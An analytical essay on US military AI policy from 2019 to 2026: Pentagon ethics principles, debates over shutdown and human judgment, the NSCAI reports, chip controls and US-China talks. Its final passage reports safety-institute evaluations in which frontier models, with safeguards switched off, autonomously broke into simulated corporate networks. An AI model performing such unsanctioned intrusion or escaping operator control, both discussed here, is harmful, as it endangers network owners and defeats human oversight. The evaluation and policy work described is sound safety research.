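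The Navy's record with reactors is impressive, but AI is a harder case. The Navy runs a modest number of reactors, engineers understand their physics well, and a single office firmly controls design and training. The Pentagon planned to use AI throughout its work, from payroll to targeting, and to buy much of it from companies that build for civilian customers. The Navy's record with other systems is also worse. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, which Brookings cites to show how complex systems can fail even without machine learning.

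The board made twelve recommendations for turning the principles into practice. Those that bear most directly on safety were:

- improve the department's testing and evaluation, and build new infrastructure for AI where existing procedures fall short;
- define benchmarks for reliability, including comparisons with human performance;
- sort the department's uses of AI by ethical, safety and legal risk;
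- fund university research on AI safety, security and robustness;
- hold an annual conference on the same subjects, with outsiders present.

The risk categories were probably the most useful idea. They would let the department move quickly with mature, low-risk software, such as a program that predicts when a truck needs repair, and apply more scrutiny to immature systems that could kill someone. Benchmarks would support this, because a commander deciding whether to rely on the drone recognizer needs to know how its error rate compares with a trained analyst's on the same footage. Other recommendations covered training, a senior steering committee, and research on deterrence, including commitments that might also benefit rival nations.

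### Objections from arms-control advocates and replies from defense officials

The most obvious complaint was that the principles were not binding. The board could only advise, and it wrote that it had not designed them to "restrict the Department's capabilities", which made them hard to take seriously as safety rules. Its supporting document did contain one real restriction, that the department should not use a system whose full deployment may lead to unintended harmful outcomes. Defense officials could also reply that the law of war and military justice already bind the people who use AI, and that the principles only had to fill gaps. That answer covers a commander who knowingly bombs a village, but it is weaker in the valley example, where everyone may have relied in good faith on a recognizer that nobody had tested in snow. The board's first recommendation was to turn the principles into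 formal department policy so that they would last.

Arms-control advocates had a more specific objection to "appropriate levels of judgment", a phrase from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and it permits such weapons if commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. News reports often described the directive as stricter than this. PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*, for example, said it required humans to be in control of automated weapons. Critics wanted the Pentagon to actually require this. The Arms Control Association asked the board to ensure human control over all weapons, and to have autonomous systems shut down automatically if they lose contact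 with their operators.

The American government had defended the word "appropriate" to other countries in 2016. Its delegation argued that the right level of human judgment depends on the weapon's function, the mission, how near civilians are and how fast conditions change. This is reasonable, since a gun that defends a ship in open sea against incoming missiles has seconds to react and few civilians nearby, while a drone over a town has more time and many more people below it. The board added that legal duties fall on people, who must not use an autonomous weapon if they expect it to cause excessive civilian harm.

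But when a standard depends so heavily on circumstances, it is easy to claim after the fact that it was met. The board chose to keep the 2012 wording, though it could have asked commanders to record what level of judgment they chose and why. That would have preserved the flexibility and given investigators something to check.

The two sides were also partly arguing about different machines. The board noted that a weapon can be autonomous without AI, as with some drones that home in on radar signals, and that an AI-equipped vessel can be unarmed. The directive covers autonomous weapons but does not address AI as such. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover much of what worried the board, including the recognizer, which only marks people on a screen for someone else to target.

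Defense officials raised a separate objection, that shutdown may come too late or at the wrong time. Shanahan had said in August 2019 that he might have only "seconds and microseconds" for some decisions. Automatic shutdown solves the problem of speed, but an enemy who learns what triggers it can disarm the system. Under the Arms Control Association's proposal, an enemy could switch off the weapon by jamming its radio link. But nobody can correct a weapon that keeps operating after losing contact. Which danger is worse depends on the weapon, since a drone that loses contact can often safely stop shooting and fly home, but a ship's missile defense cannot safely shut down.

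### What the Pentagon changed in February 2020

Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted the five principles on 21 February 2020, and his officials announced them three days later. The official text, in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, keeps the board's headings but changes much of the wording.

| Principle | Board, October 2019 | Department, February 2020 |
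|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People answer for development, deployment, use and "outcomes" | "Outcomes" removed; duty of "care" added |
| Equitable | "Avoid" unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people | "Minimize" unintended bias; no mention of harm |
| Traceable | "Technical experts" understand the systems | "Relevant personnel" understand them |
| Reliable | Test safety, security and "robustness" | Test safety, security and "effectiveness" |
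| Governable | "Human or automated" shutdown for "escalatory or other behavior" | Ability to "disengage or deactivate"; no mention of escalation |

Some of the department's changes are improvements. It replaced the board's "should" with "will", and its phrase "relevant personnel" can include commanders as well as engineers. "Minimize" is weaker than "avoid" but more realistic, since no dataset is free of bias. The loss of "outcomes" matters more, because people usually want someone to answer for the outcome. The loss of "robustness" also matters more, because a system can be very effective in the conditions its makers planned for and fail in others.

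The final shutdown principle is close to the draft that some board members had found too weak. Shanahan still told reporters that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a misbehaving system, PBS reported. The official text no longer specifies whether a person must be able to do this, though the board's wording would also have allowed a purely automatic switch.

### From responsible AI to "any lawful use"

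Officials admitted at the launch that much work remained on implementation, according to Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* (2020). In 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed all five principles in a memo on responsible AI. She argued that trust in the technology would improve military capabilities and public confidence, MeriTalk reported. The Pentagon released a strategy for carrying out the principles in 2022. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which absorbed Shanahan's center, produced policy, tools and training, according to CDAO's *Responsible AI*.

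The principles gained more force in January 2023, when the department revised Directive 3000.09 and required AI in autonomous weapons to be consistent with them. That gave weapons reviewers a reason to ask about shutdown and testing. The effect in practice is harder to judge, because we can't tell from training courses and toolkits whether the department ever kept a system out of service for failing one of the principles.

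The direction changed under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, neither named nor rescinded the five principles in an AI strategy signed on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth told staff that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, and listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers". A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not in statute.

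Hegseth also redefined "responsible AI" to mean models without "ideological 'tuning'" and without company usage policies that limit lawful military applications. He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. The strategy's list of blockers does not mention ethics, though Defense One (2026) interpreted the strategy as counting responsible AI and ethics among them. Hegseth did order that all existing AI guidance be brought into line with the new strategy.

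There is a serious argument for "any lawful use", since voters can remove a government that misuses its weapons but have no say in a software company's terms of service. The Department of the Air Force (2026) made this case in its AI strategy, writing that US law, "not arbitrary private-sector policy", should govern how it uses AI. But the board proposed its principles because it thought existing law left gaps. For example, it may be lawful to deploy a poorly tested recognizer in the wrong place.

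The Air Force strategy does not list the five principles either. It shifts the focus of the service's data and AI board from "risk management" to "aggressive barrier removal", and calls for testers to provide enough evidence for a quick decision about fielding a system. The Air Force still wants fallback mechanisms, staff who know about unintended bias, and safety checks in proportion to the mission's risk, which is close to what the Defense Innovation Board recommended in 2019. A 30-day deadline will make those checks difficult for anything that affects targeting.

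The number of systems that might need an off switch is likely to grow. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unify military drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). By early December, an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). People still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the Pentagon's definitions.

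Congress could strengthen the principles by writing them into law. The House and Senate armed services committees both included provisions on AI governance and model assessment in their versions of the 2026 defense bill, according to INSS's *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power*. If Congress made a shutdown requirement law, the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it.

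## The National Security Commission's interim report: falling behind as the main danger

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence released its interim report to Congress on 4 November 2019, four days after the Defense Innovation Board approved its principles for military AI. Eric Schmidt chaired both bodies. While the board had set out how the Pentagon should use AI, the commission worried more that the Pentagon would not get enough of it in time.

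Congress created the commission in the defense act for fiscal 2019 and told it to find ways to "advance the development" of AI for national security, an instruction that favored speed. Congressional leaders and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose its 15 members. The vice chairman, Robert Work, had set up Project Maven as deputy defense secretary.

The members agreed on seven principles:

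- American leadership in AI is a national security priority.
- Adopting AI for defense is urgent.
- Companies and the government share responsibility for the country's security.
- People remain essential, so the country must train and attract talent.
- Measures to protect technology must leave room for free inquiry.
- Ethics and strategic necessity are compatible.
- American AI must reflect American values, including the rule of law.

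The commission sorted its advice into five lines of effort: funding research, applying AI to security missions, building a skilled workforce, protecting American technology, and cooperating with other countries.

### Eight threats, with accidents last

The commission traced the threats from AI to two sources: what an adversary could do with it, and what an AI system could do without safeguards, whoever owned it. It then listed eight threats:

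- China and Russia use AI to erode American military superiority.
- AI helps a country find nuclear forces that were once safe from attack, which makes striking first more tempting.
- Powerful tools spread to criminals, terrorists and rogue states.
- Deepfakes and targeted messages distort elections and public debate.
- Governments, including democratic ones, use AI to watch their citizens.
- Malware finds and exploits weaknesses by itself.
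- Attackers corrupt, trick or reverse engineer AI systems.
- AI systems cause accidents.

The commission's list of threats ends with a single paragraph on accidents, which, unlike most of the other threats, don't require bad intentions. It gives four causes. Some countries may lower their safety standards and field systems before they are ready. AI is brittle in complex settings that differ from a stable test environment, as with the drone camera trained on deserts and flown over snow. Operators may rely too heavily on a system and let through mistakes they could have prevented. Finally, several AI systems may interact in ways that lead to "unpredictable and catastrophic outcomes".

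Overreliance on automation had already killed people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A Patriot missile battery's computer classified a British jet as hostile, the operators did not override it in time, and both of the jet's crew members died. The Army then ordered its Patriots off automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood an order and turned automatic mode back on, and an American pilot died too, according to Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018). *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines this tendency as favoring a system's output even when other information contradicts it.

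The causes also reinforce one another. A military in a hurry has less time to test a system in unusual conditions or to teach its operators when to doubt it.

### The argument for speed

The commission's central argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI will shape economic and military power, and the countries that lead in it will have the most influence over how others use it.
2. China and Russia are moving quickly, with fewer legal and ethical limits.
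3. The United States is failing to turn its strength in AI into military capability.
4. Delay therefore has victims too, including soldiers doing jobs a machine could do and civilians whom more precise weapons would have spared.
5. The government thus has an "ethical imperative to accelerate the fielding of safe, reliable, and secure AI systems".

The commission's best evidence is for the third step. It described an application that takes two weeks to build. The team may then wait more than six months for permission to share the data, another six months to a year for permission to run the software on an existing network, and several more months for updates. Officials told the commission that policy and process, rather than technical problems, caused almost all such delays. Such bureaucracy can also make systems less safe. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military accidents, traces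 some of them to flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software.

The second step is less well supported. The commission reported that about 80 percent of foreign computer scientists who earned doctorates in America stayed there, and that the country had roughly half of the world's AI startups worth over a billion dollars. It thought people might be overstating the advantage China got from its huge stock of data. In an endnote, it acknowledged reports that some of Russia's combat robots had performed poorly in real conditions, so a country can rush a weapon into use and gain little from it except experience.

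The fourth step depends on how well the machines work. A more accurate targeting system may save civilians, but the military has to show that the system is more accurate in the combat conditions it will face.

The dispute over speed is about who decides that a system is safe and how long they get to decide, since few people would object to fielding safe systems quickly. The commission acknowledged a "tension" between fielding systems fast and making sure they work reliably and safely, then warned against using technical hurdles as "excuses for inaction". It also saw a benefit in fielding software early, because users' feedback improves it. That is sensible for a program that schedules truck repairs, but early users of a system that picks targets would discover its faults when those faults harmed them or someone else.

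In a technical appendix, the commission conceded that traditional methods of checking software were insufficient for systems built on deep learning. It wrote that the science of testing "must keep pace" with new applications, and cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues on how learning systems can cause accidents. If nobody yet knew how to demonstrate that such a system was safe, the ethical imperative applied to few of the systems that mattered most in war. An impatient official could easily keep the word "accelerate" and forget the adjectives that qualified it, as Pete Hegseth nearly did in his January 2026 strategy.

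### Danzig's warning about superiority

One of the commission's sources makes the argument for speed harder to accept. The commission twice cited Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary who wrote *Technology Roulette* (2018) for CNAS, a defense think tank. Danzig understood why the military wanted technological superiority, but he denied that superiority was the same as security.

Danzig argued that deterrence discourages attacks but does not prevent accidents. New technologies also spread quickly, often to countries with weaker safety standards and less money to spend on them. As complex systems multiply and interact, accidents become more likely. He therefore expected American success in developing new technology to *increase* the risk of losing control. He predicted that the American security establishment would lose control of what it created "on a number of occasions".

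He also had little faith in human supervision. Breaking Defense illustrated the problem with an AI that wrongly blames Russia for a North Korean attack on the power grid, leaving a person to decide whether to retaliate against the wrong country. When machines supply all the information, the person approving a decision can do little to check it independently.

Danzig wanted the military to plan for failures, design systems that limit the damage, and work with its opponents on reporting systems, shared controls and treaties. His report reproduced a checklist that Jason Matheny used when he ran IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm. Before starting a program, officials had to consider how soon a rival could turn the technology into a weapon, whether they would regret developing it if it leaked, and whether they could build defenses first. Matheny later sat on the commission, but its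 interim report did not propose a checklist like this.

The commission took up Danzig's concern about accidents and his interest in talks with rivals, but left out his claim that winning adds to the danger. Its members could reply that rivals will build these systems anyway, so a slower America would face other countries' accidents with less influence over them. Danzig proposed no way to stop the competition and admitted that nobody could reliably estimate the risks.

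They differ largely on the factual question of how much American speed makes other countries hurry. If China would move at the same pace regardless, American restraint would mainly prevent American accidents. If each side speeds up because the other does, the race itself produces the lowered standards that the commission listed as a cause of accidents. The commission offered no evidence on this question. CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) had already warned that militaries were racing toward combat too fast for people to control, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had urged militaries to weigh the dangers before going "all in" on AI (EFF (2018)).

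The race framing had many supporters. CNAS's *Artificial Intel* (2019) praised the commission for its "clear-eyed recognition" of strategic competition. By March 2020, NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) referred to efforts to "win the AI competition". The commissioners would have had a stronger case if they had also said how much of a lead the country should be willing to give up for testing, since a lead is useful partly because it gives the leader time to be careful.

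### AGI set aside, loss of control left to diplomats

The commission described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the goal of building machines that can do all the intellectual tasks people can. It noted that experts disagreed widely about when AGI might arrive, and focused on narrow systems. It thought that using these responsibly would prepare the country for more autonomous machines later.

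The commission cited two pages of *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, to support its view that machines were still far inferior to people at general reasoning. Bostrom does say this on those pages, but the book was an odd choice because it is about how machines could overtake people and why people might then be unable to control them.

Setting AGI aside was defensible in 2019. The best language models struggled to keep a story consistent for a page, and the commission had plenty of more immediate problems. But uncertainty about timing is a poor reason not to prepare. The commission could have asked one agency to watch for signs that systems were becoming general, which would have cost very little. It did acknowledge in passing that AI's effects could be, "potentially, existentially threatening".

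The commission suggested that diplomatic talks on AI safety begin with the areas where AI poses "unacceptable risks of escalation or loss of control". It said American and Chinese researchers could discuss safety problems and sketch a shared research agenda in unofficial or semi-official talks. The commission was also considering an agreement with China, Russia and others that AI must never authorize the launch of nuclear weapons. It doubted that anyone could verify such a promise, but thought a shared norm might still be worth having.

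These were good ideas, and unusual in a document so concerned with rivalry. Yet whether people lose control of an American system depends mostly on how Americans build and use it. The commission supported safety research and better testing in general terms, but offered no specific plan for a system its operators could not stop.

### Closed meetings and interested members

The commission reached these judgments in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit that campaigns for privacy and open government, asked for its records and access to its meetings, received neither, and sued in September 2019. According to EPIC, the full commission met five times between March 2019 and January 2020 and opened none of those meetings to the public.

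Judge Trevor McFadden refused to order immediate disclosure in October 2019, but ruled in December that the commission was an agency subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which covers existing records. The government argued that the commission could not also be subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires open meetings. In June 2020, McFadden ruled in *EPIC v. AI Commission* that it was subject to both. The commission held its first public meeting that July, and the parties settled a year later.

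In the preface to its final report, NSCAI named transparency and the need for action as its two guiding principles. Its later public meetings partly support the claim of transparency, but a lawsuit forced the commission to open them, and both rulings came too late for the public to follow the work on the interim report.

EPIC's records also drew attention to the members' jobs. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Andrew Moore led AI at Google Cloud, and Eric Horvitz directed Microsoft's research labs. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle had competed for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, which Microsoft won ten days before the interim report came out. The commission recommended significant investment in cloud computing. Schmidt, who still owned a large stake in Google's parent company, filed a 38-page ethics disclosure. He chaired both the commission and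 the Defense Innovation Board when the commission commended the board's principles.

None of this proves that anyone shaped a recommendation to benefit an employer. Congress wanted people who understood AI, and in 2019 many of them worked for companies that sold it. The commission's staff also heard from critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, which spoke for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. But those groups had no vote, and people who have spent their careers building or buying technology are likely to notice the disadvantages of having too little of it.

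Some of the favorable reception also came from an organization linked to the commission. CSET, then directed by Matheny, published a response that backed the commission's ideas on chip equipment as consistent with CSET's own. The response also encouraged the Pentagon to "take chances and risks with technologies".

### The final report and the chip controls

The commission approved its final report on 1 March 2021. The report called on Congress to raise non-defense spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. It also called for risk assessments of federal AI systems, an independent auditor and a task force to recommend legal limits. EPIC had urged the commission to propose binding limits and not to "kick the can down the road", and complained that the final report offered Congress no substantive limits on AI use to enact. The commission also declined to support a ban on autonomous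 weapons.

Its advice on computer chips came closer to becoming policy. In 2019 the commission had pointed out that companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands made about 90 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment. Export controls on these machines could work because so few countries made them, whereas AI software was already freely available. The commission insisted that the allies act together, because if the United States acted alone, China would buy elsewhere and American companies would lose sales.

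In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced chip-making equipment and the most powerful AI chips. Japan and the Netherlands followed by tightening their own rules in 2023. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, which suggests the controls hurt. They also gave China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, as business and academic leaders had warned the commission in 2019. US policy has also been inconsistent. In December 2025 Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

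### Talks with China

The commission strengthened its nuclear proposal in its final report, recommending that the United States publicly state that only people may authorize the use of nuclear weapons and seek the same commitment from China and Russia. At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

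The statement closely resembled the unverified norm the commission had in mind. Russia was not part of it, and neither leader gave up anything he was known to want. The statement also covers only the final decision. If an AI system wrongly reports incoming missiles, a president could still order a launch because of that error, which is the weakness Danzig saw in human supervision.

Trump and Xi went further on accidents in September 2026, when they agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They also set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with an exchange planned for November (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Stan (2026) reported in *'Always under human control'* that China's account of the talks included keeping AI under human control. The incident channel is close to what Danzig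 recommended in 2018. Its value will depend on whether a government that has just lost control of something is willing to use it. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a shared risk but expected competition to hinder cooperation.

### Two forecasts, seven years later

The commission put narrow AI under the heading "The Foreseeable Future". ChatGPT appeared about three years later, in November 2022, and soon one model could draft a contract, debug a program and explain a medical scan report. The leading systems are no longer narrow, though people still argue over whether any of them qualifies as AGI.

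This matters for safety because general models acquire dangerous skills that nobody set out to teach them. The UK's AI Security Institute considers hacking ability to be increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A government that watches only for purpose-built cyberweapons would miss hacking ability that emerges this way.

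The commission did much better on malware, predicting that intelligent malware would "autonomously find and exploit system weaknesses". In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, the AI Security Institute found. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a harder network it then built, with no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reported that the institute had expected its test to last "for a lot longer".

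The testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The commission also predicted malware that could attack and defend at once, which this test did not examine. Still, the central part of the forecast has come true, since software can now find its own way into a network.

The commission expected adversaries to be the ones using such software, but an American company built this model while the United States was ahead. Matheny's old checklist is more useful here than the idea of a race, because officials now have to consider what would happen if someone stole the model.
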